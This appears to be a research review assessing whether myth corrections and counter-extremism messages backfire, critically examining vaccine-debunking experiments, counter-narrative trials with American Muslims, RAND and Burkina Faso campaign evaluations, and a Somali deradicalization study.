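Health agencies have long worried that repeating a myth makes it familiar and that people later mistake familiarity for truth. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the most cited evidence for this is an unpublished study of a leaflet that set vaccine myths beside facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with vaccine myths and facts, which found no backfire either immediately or a week later.

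In *Different vaccination debunking interventions* (2025), Morgan, Kornides and colleagues again tested the worry that stating a myth before correcting it can backfire. Their randomized experiment included 892 US adults with concerns about vaccine safety. A control group saw no message, and the others saw a myth followed by a fact, a fact followed by a myth and another fact, or facts alone. Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) gives the example of the myth that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. No format weakened people's intention to be vaccinated. Only the myth-then-fact format, the one thought to be risky, strengthened it, and only among people who had already completed their first course of vaccination.

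This is good evidence against a general backfire but weaker evidence about the people most reluctant to be vaccinated. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports that 65 percent of the 531 participants with no dose or one dose did not intend to have another within a year. Their stated intention could hardly have fallen further, so the study might not have detected a message that hardened their opposition. The researchers warned against dismissing concerns about backfire and called for studies of repeated exposure.

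Other recent experiments found backfires, but in narrower circumstances. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) simulated a WhatsApp conversation about vaccine disinformation. A correction that cited science backfired in early 2021, when uncertainty was high, but was merely ineffective among vaccine sceptics in 2024. In *Social Media Misinformation Wars*, Zhang, Peng and Zhu (2025) tested public health agencies' corrections on 2,769 people in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. Corrections framed to stress causes backfired among people cynical about politics in Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

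Data from social media are harder to interpret. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that the accounts with the most misleading records posted more after their first correction. But the corrections were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the increase, and posting more does not necessarily mean holding a belief more firmly.

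On the whole, the old claim that corrections generally backfire is wrong. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* cites a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín that reached the same conclusion and found that a correction's success depends on the topic, context and audience. Corrections may still backfire in rare cases with particular audiences.

### From vaccine myths to violent extremism

Corrections rarely backfire, which is some reason to expect that counter-extremist messages rarely do either. If contrary evidence generally hardened opinions, it should have done so on at least one of the 52 issues Wood and Porter studied, or among opponents of gun control in the days after a massacre. Anyone who predicts a backfire therefore needs a more specific reason than people's dislike of being contradicted, and extremism may provide one.

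Identity may explain the resistance in campaigns C and D in the table, but resistance alone does not produce the result in campaign B. A man who thinks of himself as a defender of his people can accept that one atrocity video was fake and keep all his other reasons for fighting. He would have to give up much more to accept that his whole cause is a fraud. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites the view that beliefs about topics involving political identity are especially resistant to change.

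Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that claims people considered important were no more likely to backfire than trivial ones, but they did not recruit committed conspiracy believers or violent extremists. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested deeply held attitudes more directly, using counterarguments that GPT-3, an early language model, tailored to participants. Wippell, in *What Drives Polarization*, summarizes their findings as showing that how people argue matters as well as what they argue about. There is still little evidence that identity turns resistance into backfire.

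Group ties could matter more. A member of a militant group who changes his mind may lose his friends, his home or his marriage, a risk that someone conceding a point in an anonymous online survey doesn't face. The source of a correction may matter as well. Nieman Lab summarized three experiments with 1,217 people in which corrections reduced belief in misinformation on average, but were 52 percent more likely to backfire if they came from a political opponent. That increase is relative, so such backfires may still have been rare. The finding may nonetheless apply to counter-radicalization, because a government is always an outsider to its violent opponents.

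The best evidence concerns distrust of the state. Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,420 parents in Kazakhstan for *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*. Trust in institutions is low there, and compulsory COVID-19 vaccination had left lasting resentment. Among parents who saw no endorsement, 76 percent said they would vaccinate their children against measles, mumps and rubella or had already done so. Reading that the president, the country's chief sanitary doctor or its highest Muslim authority had endorsed the vaccine lowered that figure by 6 to 7 percentage points. Among non-Muslims it fell by 11 to 12 points, though the sample was too small for precise subgroup estimates.

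This is a backfire in the strict sense, because the study had a randomized control group and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. It was caused by an endorsement rather than a correction, so no one could have predicted it from the reassuring record of fact-checks. The Kazakh parents were ordinary people deciding about a routine vaccine, whereas a state video against an armed group has to persuade viewers who may regard the state as the enemy. Only trials of counter-narratives with such viewers can show whether they react the same way.

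## Experiments on counter-narratives and the people at greatest risk

Very few experiments on counter-narratives have involved people who regard the state as an enemy. Most participants have been students, and the best-known warning that counter-narratives can backfire comes from an experiment that used a personality trait as a stand-in for risk. That experiment is good evidence that counter-narratives work less well on people with the trait, but not that they make those people more extreme.

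### The Campbell review

The main review of this research was published in 2020 by Carthy and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 19 studies from 2000 to 2018. Its overall analysis used 18 of them, with 2,627 participants whose average age was 24. Twelve studies were randomized trials, and 14 took place in universities or high schools. The review included only studies in which researchers challenged a hostile story that participants already believed or had been shown in the study.

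Few of these stories came from extremist groups, and most were prejudices about another people. To counter them, Israeli high-school students read about Poles who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust, Romanians read favourable accounts of Hungarians, and American students watched film clips of Muslims helping their neighbours. Carthy and colleagues counted such prejudice as a risk factor because hostility to an out-group is part of extremist belief, but holding a prejudice of this kind is still far from joining a militia.

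In the eleven randomized trials with usable figures, counter-narratives lowered risk factors by 0.38 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.23 to 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of the people who received a counter-narrative scored below the control group's average. Results varied between trials more than chance would explain. Given this variation, the true effect in a new trial of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 0.8 standard deviations to about zero.

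CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates ways of preventing crime, gives the effect as 0.23, which is the weak end of the interval rather than the estimate. It rates counter-narratives "Effective" for reducing risk factors. An official reading quickly could easily take this to mean that they reduce violent extremism, which hardly any of the trials measured.

The table shows the results by technique. Negative numbers mean lower risk. An "alternative account" retells the same events from another point of view, unlike an alternative narrative.

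| Technique | Example | Trials | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who defy a stereotype | News clips of Muslims volunteering at Christmas | 6 | −0.40 | −0.70 to −0.11 |
| Alternative account | A trailer for a documentary on non-violent Palestinian protest | 3 | −0.39 | −0.53 to −0.26 |
| Inoculation | Counter-arguments before a film blaming the US government for the 9/11 attacks | 1 | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.28 |
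| Persuasion through a sympathetic character | A story about friends who disagree over campus demonstrations | 1 | 0.08 | −0.39 to 0.55 |

Carthy and colleagues advise against persuasive storytelling, but a single randomized trial is a weak basis for that advice, and the differences between techniques could be due to chance. In some of the successful studies, the cause of the effect is also unclear. The Israeli students heard a talk by a Polish rescuer and read about other rescuers, so meeting the speaker may have mattered more than the stories.

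The other seven studies in the analysis had no usable control group and compared people's answers before and after. They found a reduction of only 0.05, which is compatible with no change. These results deserve less weight because before-and-after comparisons can miss a real benefit as easily as they can show a false one.

### An apparent backfire, and the missing evidence on violence

On average, counter-narratives reduced realistic threat, the fear that another group endangers one's safety or position, by 0.60 standard deviations. They had no clear average effect on symbolic threat, the feeling that the other group's values endanger one's own. But in the study that showed Americans clips of helpful Muslims, symbolic threat rose by 1.68 standard deviations, a very large increase that looks alarming.

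Carthy and colleagues treat this as evidence that a counter-narrative can make matters worse. The wording of the questionnaire suggests a milder explanation. One of its statements, "most people would think less of a Muslim", is about other people's prejudice. The viewers' own attitudes improved sharply on questions such as whether they could see themselves renting a room to a Muslim. The clips may have made viewers like Muslims more while also convincing them that other people were more prejudiced than they had thought.

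The evidence on violence is even thinner. The review's plain-language summary has the heading "no effect on intent to act violently", but none of the three studies behind it asked participants whether they intended to be violent. One asked Americans a foreign policy question, whether they supported US military action in Muslim countries. In the other two, German participants watched extremist videos followed by counter-narratives and rated their agreement with extremist statements, such as that the caliphate offers Muslims the solution to their problems. Agreement didn't change, but there was also little sign that the extremist videos had influenced anyone, so the counter-narratives may have had nothing to undo.

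Carthy and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive in the body of the review, and the later *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* repeats that conclusion. The review does not prove that counter-narratives fail to prevent violence, or that they are safe for people close to committing it.

### Need for closure

Bélanger and colleagues asked whether counter-narratives work on the American Muslims most likely to radicalize. Few committed supporters of a terrorist group will fill in a survey, so the researchers looked for a trait that might identify people at risk and chose need for closure.

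Need for closure is the desire for any firm answer to a question rather than confusion or ambiguity. People with a strong need for it tend to "seize" on the first information that lets them reach a judgement and then "freeze" on it. A juror like this might make up her mind after the first witness and resent the second for complicating things. People high in need for closure also prefer absolute values and clear instructions, and they are quick to reject members of their group who dissent.

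Extremist propaganda might appeal to people with a strong need for closure because it divides the world into good and evil, and the groups behind it offer strict rules and a definite purpose. Bélanger and colleagues cite research on people imprisoned for links to Islamic State or the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. Prisoners with a stronger need for closure were more supportive of suicide bombings and armed struggle.

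The trait is still a very weak marker of risk. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores at least one standard deviation above the average, the level Bélanger and colleagues called high. Nearly all of those people will never have any involvement with a terrorist group. A link found among prisoners also can't show how well the trait predicts who in the general public will be recruited.

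The prediction, which combined need for closure with reactance, was that people who badly want their beliefs to stay settled would resist a counter-narrative that attacks one of those beliefs and would hold the belief more firmly.

### The trial with American Muslims

The participants first answered questions about their religion and their need for closure. Those assigned to a counter-narrative then read that some people had shared their thoughts on the conflict in Iraq and Syria. After this introduction, they read one of the nine messages from the government, an imam or a defector. The social version described wrecked schools and hospitals and the killing of women and children. The political version called the fighters arrogant opportunists who lie to people and prey on their loneliness and ignorance. The religious version quoted a verse of the Quran that likens taking one life to killing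 all of humanity. Every version ended by saying that Islamic State's violence is unacceptable.

Readers of the control text averaged 3.39 on the seven-point scale of support for Islamic State, while readers of the nine counter-narratives averaged about 2.99, estimated from the published figures. After adjustment for age, education, politics and other traits, reading a counter-narrative was associated with lower support (β = −0.107, p = .043). If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred.

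Bélanger and colleagues compared each of the nine messages with the control text, and only two did clearly better. Support was 0.79 points lower after the defector's political message and 0.49 points lower after the imam's social message. Content mattered more than the speaker. Political messages worked best, and religious ones had no significant effect.

The study became famous for finding that the messages' benefit shrank as readers' need for closure increased (interaction β = 0.154, p = .003). In separate tests of the nine messages, this interaction was significant for five: all three religious messages and the social messages from the defector and the imam. Bélanger and colleagues called these five results boomerang effects and wrote that the messages had backfired among people at greater risk of radicalization.

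### Did support rise among people with a strong need for closure?

In a follow-up test, Bélanger and colleagues checked whether support for Islamic State rose with need for closure among the people who read each message and, separately, among those who read the control text. Support rose with need for closure in the message groups, though not always significantly, and fell slightly in the control group. Showing a backfire would instead require comparing people with a strong need for closure who read a message with people who had an equally strong need for closure but read the control text.

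That pattern is possible even if a message helps everyone. Suppose all readers would score 3 on support without the message, and reading it lowers the score to 2 for those with a weak need for closure and to 2.9 for those with a strong need. Among people who read the message, support would then rise with need for closure, even though the message reduced it in both groups.

Adding two published coefficients, one for the message and one for the interaction, gives a rough estimate of the missing comparison. The sum applies to people one standard deviation above the average in need for closure. For all nine messages together, it is −0.112 + 0.154 = +0.042. (The −0.112 differs slightly from −0.107 because it comes from the model that includes the interaction.) The table gives the sums for the five messages that supposedly backfired. Its last two columns convert them into points on the seven-point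 scale, where positive numbers mean more support for Islamic State than in the control group.

| Message | Message coefficient | Interaction | Sum | Strong need for closure | Weak need for closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, US government | −0.02 | 0.27 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.58 |
| Religious, defector | −0.13 | 0.25 | +0.12 | +0.24 | −0.76 |
| Religious, imam | −0.13 | 0.28 | +0.15 | +0.30 | −0.82 |
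| Social, defector | −0.13 | 0.39 | +0.26 | +0.52 | −1.04 |
| Social, imam | −0.26 | 0.27 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −1.06 |

The conversion into points is inferred from the paper's other numbers. Readers of the imam's social message averaged 2.90 and readers of the control text 3.39, a gap of 0.49 points, but the coefficient for that message is only −0.26. Each coefficient therefore seems to be about half the gap in points, so doubling the sums gives the difference in points. The slopes reported for the separate groups are consistent with this. The pooled sum needs a larger multiplier because only about a tenth of the participants read the control text, and it converts to about 0.14 points.

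On these figures, the imam's social message did not backfire. It lowered support by about a point among people with a weak need for closure and had no effect on people with a strong one. That is a disappointing result for a campaign aimed at people at risk, but not a harmful one. The government's religious message and the defector's social message are more likely to have backfired, since the figures imply that each raised support by about half a point.

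None of these sums comes with a significance test, but the published p-values allow a crude estimate of the uncertainty if the errors in the two coefficients are independent. For the defector's social message, the difference among people with a strong need for closure could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than a point. For all nine messages together, it could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.6. So a backfire is possible, but the trial doesn't demonstrate one. Testing the difference directly in the raw data could settle the matter for this sample.

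### Other weaknesses of the trial

All nine comparisons used the same control group of roughly 90 people. If a few control-group members with a strong need for closure happened to be unusually hostile to Islamic State, every message would look worse for readers with that need. Five significant interactions are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

The control group's results also cast some doubt on need for closure as a marker of risk. Participants in this group had read nothing about Islamic State before giving their opinions, so if the trait marked risk, those with a higher need for closure should have supported Islamic State more. If anything they supported it less, although this could easily be due to chance.

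Bélanger and colleagues measured the trait with only two statements, one about liking an orderly life and the other about disliking unpredictability. Answers to the two were only moderately correlated (0.41). A noisy measure usually makes an interaction look weaker instead of creating a false one, so the true interaction may be stronger than the published one. But many contented people would agree with both statements, so agreement is weak evidence that someone is open to extremism.

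The study also never measured reactance, since nobody asked participants whether they felt angry or pressured, or what they were thinking as they read. The pattern across messages doesn't fit the theory well either. The political message came closest to insulting its readers, warning that recruiters would exploit "your weaknesses", including "simple ignorance", but it produced no significant interaction, whichever speaker delivered it. The religious message, a quotation and a one-sentence verdict, produced one for every speaker. Closure-minded readers may have found the verse less relevant or disliked having a settled question reopened, and neither response requires a threat to their freedom.

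The sample was also unusual. Forty-nine percent of participants had postgraduate degrees, 68.5 percent were white, and nearly two-thirds were between 35 and 49. Average support for Islamic State was 3.03 on a scale where 1 meant no agreement, which is surprisingly high for ordinary members of an online survey panel and may partly reflect careless answers. Support was also higher among better-educated participants. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too white and too educated, and call for replications in countries that produced many foreign fighters, such as France and Belgium.

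Finally, they planned for 77 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized difference between two messages. Detecting a difference in how a message affects two kinds of people generally takes a much larger sample.

### The case for taking the warning seriously

The trial's strengths are that it was randomized, had a proper control text, and tested a prediction the researchers derived from theory. It also examined whether a message works on the people it is meant for, a question most evaluators of counter-messaging had avoided. The pooled interaction would be hard to attribute to chance in sampling, unless the small control group happened to be unusual.

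Even without a backfire, the interaction would be a serious problem because the benefit would go mainly to people at less risk. In the pooled figures, the estimated benefit disappears at a need-for-closure score of about 6 out of 7. The same calculation gives a rise of about 0.4 points at the top of the scale, but this estimate is even less certain than those above and assumes that the effect changes at a steady rate.

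Bélanger and colleagues draw different advice from this in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they tell policymakers to avoid counter-narratives. In the discussion, they suggest choosing audiences carefully, perhaps through one-to-one conversation, so that susceptible people don't see messages meant for others. In the conclusion, they allow counter-narratives "only after careful consideration". This last position fits the evidence best, because a total ban would also rule out the defector's political message, which had the best average result of the nine and no significant interaction with need for closure.

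### Attempts to repeat the result

Bélanger's later work is the main support for the backfire claim. *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession* (Bélanger, 2021) reports similar results from experiments with environmentalists, supporters of Black Lives Matter, Republicans and opponents of abortion. If the pattern holds across such different causes, it can't be a quirk of one online sample of Muslims. But these are mainstream movements, and people who resist criticism of them are not necessarily moving towards violence.

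The same article proposes self-affirmation, in which people first express their core values, as a remedy. Counter-narratives reduced support for ideological violence when people did this beforehand and tended to backfire otherwise. Bélanger argues that people whose self-worth depends on a cause treat criticism of it as an attack on themselves, and that affirming their other values makes the attack less threatening. If this is right, the preparation for a message could matter as much as its wording. Need for closure would also not fully explain the backfire, because a threat to self-worth is different from a dislike of ambiguity. Bélanger nonetheless describes the 2020 participants whose support rose as people at greater risk of "ideological obsession", a trait that the 2020 trial did not measure.

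In *Challenging extremism*, Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2023) studied whether counter-narratives make jihadist ideology less attractive among Sunni Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. Their two-phase design included a randomized trial. The choice of region answers the complaint about white American postgraduates, but the study is not an independent check because Bélanger led both trials.

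No other team seems to have repeated the 2020 trial. The most similar study is a laboratory experiment in which Carthy and Sarma (2021) randomly assigned 150 people to a story justifying terrorist violence, one of two counter-narratives, or a control. Hassan and colleagues, who are preparing a review of government campaigns, describe the evidence on such campaigns as sparse and disjointed. But they also see a recent rise in the number and quality of evaluations, including some randomized trials.

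A replication would ideally recruit several hundred people with a strong need for closure, or better still with some sympathy for an armed group, and compare those who read a message with those who didn't. It would measure anger and counter-arguing as well as support. Even then, its participants would have agreed to take part and read what the researchers gave them, whereas outside a trial, someone who distrusts the sender can close a video after a few seconds. In *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver list refusal to participate among the main reasons laboratory successes may not carry over to the real world, along with modest effects that reach only a small fraction of the relevant audience.

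## What evaluations of campaigns and deradicalization programmes found

Evaluations that properly measured the effects of live campaigns found small benefits and signs of harm that were hard to interpret. The clearest case of harm comes from a rehabilitation programme in Somalia, where a message made former militants less willing to rejoin their group but more accepting of coercion.

### Thirty reports on 25 campaigns

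Treacy and colleagues reviewed live campaigns, searching nine databases and the websites of 62 organizations. They found 30 reports on 25 campaigns, and seven of the reports were about one project, Breaking the ISIS Brand. They rated one report high quality, eight moderate and 21 low. They thought the conclusions of 14 reports were overstated or didn't match the results.

In *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, a summary of the review, Reed, Glazzard and Treacy report that no evaluation measured a change in behaviour. They suspect that many campaigns are never evaluated or that their evaluations are never published. If sponsors prefer to publish good news, evidence of backfire is especially likely to be missing.

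Only three evaluations directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups, and two of them found no significant difference. The third was a 2023 trial by Bélanger and others in the Middle East and North Africa. One group that saw counter-messages scored slightly lower on Islamic extremism than the control group (p = .01), while another scored slightly higher (p = .02). In the results table of Treacy and colleagues' review, the higher-scoring group also showed less reactance than the control group, which is the opposite of what reactance theory predicts, but the review's text describes the reactance results differently. Treacy and colleagues rated the trial low quality, partly because they couldn't tell how the researchers had recruited and randomized participants.

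### Why views and likes can't show benefit or harm

Most evaluators relied on social media figures. A view means only that a video played, perhaps automatically. One Breaking the ISIS Brand video had almost 1.7 million views in 24 days, but people clicked to play it only 266,857 times, and the average viewer watched about 8 percent of it. The campaign was aimed at Sunni Muslims, but most comments came from Shia Muslims, who were hostile to Islamic State.

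Even if every viewer had been a potential recruit, the view count would not show whether the video put them off the group, bored them or made them angry. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a measure of people's attitudes or behaviour, and a control group.

Likes and comments come from people who choose to respond. Say No to Terror, a campaign in the Middle East, received 954,000 likes and no negative comments on Facebook. On YouTube, 60 percent of its 281 comments were negative, often because viewers distrusted the campaign's undisclosed sponsor, and people made 359 parodies of its videos. An evaluator could judge the campaign a success or a failure depending on the website, and neither site's figures measure whether anyone changed their mind.

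The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2016), a London organization that works on extremism, used a more demanding measure in a study of three campaigns. It treated sustained engagement, whether constructive or antagonistic, as evidence of impact. Someone who keeps replying is at least paying attention, but a long argument may not change either side's views.

Surveys are also weak evidence if they only reach people who don't find terrorist groups appealing. In one evaluation of the Breaking the ISIS Brand videos, participants' answers didn't change significantly after they saw the videos, and none of them found terrorist groups appealing. The evaluators still concluded that the videos protected people against recruitment.

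### RAND's trials in Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines

The US State Department asked RAND, an American research organization, to run a more rigorous evaluation. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* describes randomized trials in three countries.

The Nigerian trial tested *Ina Mafita*, a radio talk show meant to encourage mentoring and sympathy for kidnap victims. As *Countering Violent Extremism in Nigeria* reports, the researchers recruited 2,064 people by text message and randomly assigned them to listen each week to either the show or professional football. People assigned the show came to see being a role model as more important. They also had slightly more faith in local committees that reintegrate young people at risk, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their views of kidnap victims didn't change, and the value they placed on diversity either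 stayed the same or fell.

The show's producer, Equal Access International, had drawn a much stronger conclusion. It collected hundreds of testimonies about the radio project that included *Ina Mafita* (Equal Access International, 2018), and its *The Way Forward* credits the programmes with having "curbed youth involvement in violent groups". Favourable testimonies can't establish that without a comparison group. RAND's trial had one, but the main gain it found was in an attitude to role models.

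In Indonesia, RAND tested social media posts promoting tolerance, with hashtags meaning "I am your friend" and "Aren't you tired?". Bodine-Baron, Marrone and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Violent Extremism in Indonesia*, recruited 1,570 young people through Facebook and showed them either these posts or ordinary advertisements and public service announcements. The campaign appeared to improve attitudes to promoting inclusivity online, but only because the control group's attitudes suddenly worsened. It had a strong and significant effect in the wrong direction on attitudes to living in separated communities. Treacy and colleagues list a second negative result, on judging people by their appearance.

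The Philippine trial recruited 1,200 people in Mindanao to test *Saranggola*, a 48-episode radio drama about women's empowerment and good governance. According to a summary of a talk by three of the researchers, published by SMA (2020), a US defence research programme, the treatment and control groups had very different proportions of men and women, which suggested biased enrolment. Earthquakes then disrupted the data collection. The two groups' results were almost the same, but given these problems, this is weak evidence that the drama had no effect.

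### Backfire or chance?

The published Nigerian results include no effect on views of kidnap victims and only a possible negative effect on how much listeners valued diversity. The summary of the talk therefore overstates them when it describes a "boomerang effect" on diversity and on empathy for kidnap victims. The show never explicitly discussed diversity, so listeners are unlikely to have been resisting a message to value it. Chance is a more likely explanation, because a study that measures many attitudes will often find one or two moving the wrong way by chance alone.

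The Indonesian result is harder to dismiss because it was statistically strong and concerned the campaign's own subject. Posts about division might have made separation seem more normal, or participants may have misread them, since one of the two messages confused people. But the data were poor. Treacy and colleagues note that some were falsified or questionable, and that the people who answered the follow-up survey weren't representative of those who had started. The control group's score on another question also dropped suddenly for unknown reasons, and a similar swing in the other direction could make the campaign look harmful.

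The Indonesian result may be a backfire, and researchers should try to replicate it. Even if it is real, it concerns attitudes to living apart from other groups, not support for violence.

### A radio drama in Burkina Faso

The only evaluation that Treacy and colleagues rated high quality was Bilali (2022), *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention*. It had 2,904 participants, 22 from each of 132 villages in the Sahel region of Burkina Faso. In villages randomly assigned to the treatment, participants met for an hour a week over 12 weeks and listened to six months' worth of a radio drama before its broadcast. The control villages carried on as usual. Randomizing whole villages made participants less likely to pass the drama on to neighbours in the control group.

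One to four weeks after the sessions ended, the average score for justifying violence was about 3 percent lower in the villages that heard the drama than in the others (1.423 against 1.467, p = .04). The difference in willingness to work with the police was larger, at 63.3 percent against 57.8 percent. Trust in the police and beliefs about their fairness didn't change, so the drama seems to have affected what people intended to do without improving their opinion of the police.

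These gains are modest, and the drama may not have caused all of them. The control villages had no weekly gatherings, and participants in the treatment villages also took part in a guided discussion. After 12 weeks, those participants probably knew which answers the researchers hoped for. Still, the reported outcomes showed no backfire, even though the trial took place in a region with active militant groups.

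### Celebrities against ethnic hate on X

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that measured what people did. The researchers identified 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, reposted or liked ethnic hate at least twice. They randomly assigned about half to receive a 42-second video as an advertisement between November 2023 and April 2024. In the video, seven celebrities from several ethnic groups asked fellow Nigerians to stop posting hate because it "contributes to violence and makes us all less safe".

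Users assigned to the video posted 2.5 percent less hate than the control group (p = .032), but X delivered the advertisement to only 45.8 percent of them. If the advertisement had no effect on those who never received it, it reduced hate among those who did by about 5.5 percent (2.5 / 0.458). About three-quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months.

This is good evidence that a short message can reduce hateful posting, but people may have posted less hate only because they used X less. Their total posting fell by 4.6 percent, more than their hateful posting did, although the difference could be due to chance. The campaign therefore didn't clearly make the average post less hateful.

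The benefit also seems to have missed the people who most needed to change. Hate posts fell by 3.2 percent among the half of users whose earlier posts had contained a smaller share of hate, but didn't change significantly among the more hateful half. Jahani and colleagues don't report a backfire in that group, but a non-significant result can't rule out a small one.

The study also covered 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience that was assigned to the video, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9 percent less. Reposts by people outside the experiment fell by 2.1 percent, though this result was less certain (p = .075). A campaign may therefore limit a hateful person's influence by changing the audience, even if it can't change that person.

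### From counter-messages to extremist videos

A campaign that annoys nobody can still do harm if a website's recommendation system leads viewers from a counter-narrative to the propaganda it opposes. Videos against extremism share many keywords and topics with extremist videos, so software that matches similar content may recommend extremist videos to people who watch the campaign's.

Treacy and colleagues include a 2018 study by Schmitt and others that mapped YouTube's recommendations around two campaigns, #WhatIS and ExitUSA. Viewers could reach extremist content within two clicks of the campaign videos. The videos had weaker links to other counter-messages, so viewers who kept watching might not find more of them.

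The study shows that such a path existed, but not how many people took it. The researchers used a blank profile with no browsing history or cookies, whereas YouTube tailors its suggestions to regular users. The results may also be out of date, since platforms keep changing their recommendations.

Evaluators can still easily overlook this danger. Suppose a video slightly reduces sympathy for a militant group among 1,000 viewers, but five of them go on to a recruiter's channel they would not otherwise have found. A survey immediately after the video would record only the drop in sympathy. To detect the harm, evaluators would have to track what viewers watched next and compare it with what a control group watched. An AI persuader built into a social media app could create the same problem if the app based its next recommendations on the subject of the conversation.

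### Former al-Shabaab members in Somalia

Randomized trials of deradicalization programmes are rare. In *The Power of Narratives in Transforming Ex-Combatants into Agents of Peace*, Goto, Hara and colleagues (2026) studied 246 defectors from al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia. The sample covered nearly all the defectors in the country's rehabilitation centres in January 2025.

All participants attended eight weekly 45-minute sessions on subjects such as motivation, setting goals and getting on with others. The instructors also presented a randomly chosen half of them as future "agents of peace". In the session on role models, for example, this group heard about former fighters who had become peace activists, while the control group heard about people who had succeeded in other fields.

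The table gives results from a month after the last session. The researchers adjusted the p-values in the final column for the number of outcomes they tested.

| Belief or intention | Control group | Effect of the peace message (percentage points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rejoin al-Shabaab for some level of pay | 27.5% | −17.9 | .005 |
| Al-Shabaab's existence is justifiable to stabilize communities | 36.8% | −14.7 | .023 |
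| There are ways to solve problems without violence | 86.6% | −23.9 | .001 |
| Forcing someone to convert to your religion is justified | 20.0% | +14.6 | .047 |
| Would stay alone rather than interact with non-Muslims | 15.6% | +11.7 | .110 |
| Fighting is the only form of jihad | 12.5% | +4.0 | .668 |

The message made people much less attached to al-Shabaab, but it also made them much less likely to believe in non-violent solutions and more likely to approve of forced conversion. Goto and colleagues write in their abstract that conservative religious views "persist", which understates the problem.

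These two changes are backfires relative to the standard programme. They are unlikely to be due to chance, especially the fall in belief in non-violent solutions. Participants also don't seem to have just told the staff what they wanted to hear. A wish to please the staff could explain why fewer said they would rejoin al-Shabaab, but it is unlikely to have made participants less supportive of non-violence. About a fifth of the participants had left the study by the final survey, mostly because the centres had released them, but the two groups still had similar backgrounds.

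Goto and colleagues suggest that some participants understood peacebuilding in strict religious terms and came to see coercion as a way to protect their community. The shift towards coercive views was stronger among graduates of Quranic schools, which supports this explanation. Reactance is a less obvious explanation because the message offered people an honourable role and did not attack their beliefs, but the researchers did not measure whether participants felt angry or threatened.

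The result shows how disengagement and deradicalization can move in opposite directions. The message may still save lives if fewer of these people return to al-Shabaab, but an evaluator who asked only about rejoining would have called it a complete success. Designers of an AI persuader could make the same mistake if they measured loyalty to a group and didn't ask about violence.

### Mentoring, case management and online outreach

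The closest human precedent for a persuasive chatbot is one-to-one work, in which a mentor meets someone regularly to talk through their beliefs, grievances and plans. Mentoring can be one part of case management, which Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) describe in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* as a way to structure tailored services for people who are involved in violent extremism or at risk of it. Other services might include treatment for depression or help finding a job.

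Evidence that counter-radicalization work prevents violence is very limited. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, reviewed programmes outside the criminal justice system for people aged 19 or under. The review searched 70 academic and other sources and included 29 studies, but only one had a design strong enough to test effectiveness.

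That study, by Kolbe in 2019, compared young people at risk who attended a group programme with others who also received individual support at home. Those with home support were less likely to join a violent extremist group, with an odds ratio of 0.18. If 20 in 100 would have joined after the group programme alone, about four in 100 would have joined with home support, but the confidence interval is wide, from one to 18. The study was not randomized, and families who accept home visits may already be better able to keep their children out of trouble. Lewis and colleagues judged its risk of bias to be serious.

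They concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to endorse these programmes or to call them ineffective. They could say more about how the programmes work in practice. Good relationships between staff and clients helped, as did flexibility and cooperation between agencies. Programmes often struggled to reach the people most at risk.

ISD has also tried direct online outreach, which is closer to what a chatbot does because a stranger starts the conversation in writing. The review by Treacy and colleagues doesn't cover outreach separately, but it does include *Jamal al-Khatib – My Path!*, an Austrian campaign of videos and discussions whose videos had 200,000 views in the first season and 450,000 in the second. Some followers also liked neo-Salafist pages, and extremists spammed the campaign, which suggests that it reached at least part of its intended audience. The evaluators called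 it a success because it gave people space to discuss difficult issues. That is a reasonable aim for youth work, but it doesn't show whether anyone became less sympathetic to jihadists.

Other evaluations in the review give some idea of what people resist. On a website for people drawn to the far right, articles about personal reasons for getting involved were more popular than rebuttals of ideology. About half of a small sample of users said the site had helped them reconsider their involvement. When Breaking the ISIS Brand bought advertisements on Facebook, some viewers asked why the videos had appeared in their feeds and why the campaign was targeting them. Videos in another of its campaigns reached 118,559 people, but nobody contacted the campaign directly.

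An unsolicited message from a chatbot could raise the same suspicion. People who seek out a chatbot may be more receptive, but they are also more likely to have doubts about extremism already, so comparing them with people who never sought help would overstate the chatbot's effect. The Kolbe study tested support in the home on top of a group programme, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from conversation, which is the part of the work a chatbot could most easily take over.

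## Source credibility: governments, clerics, former extremists and machines

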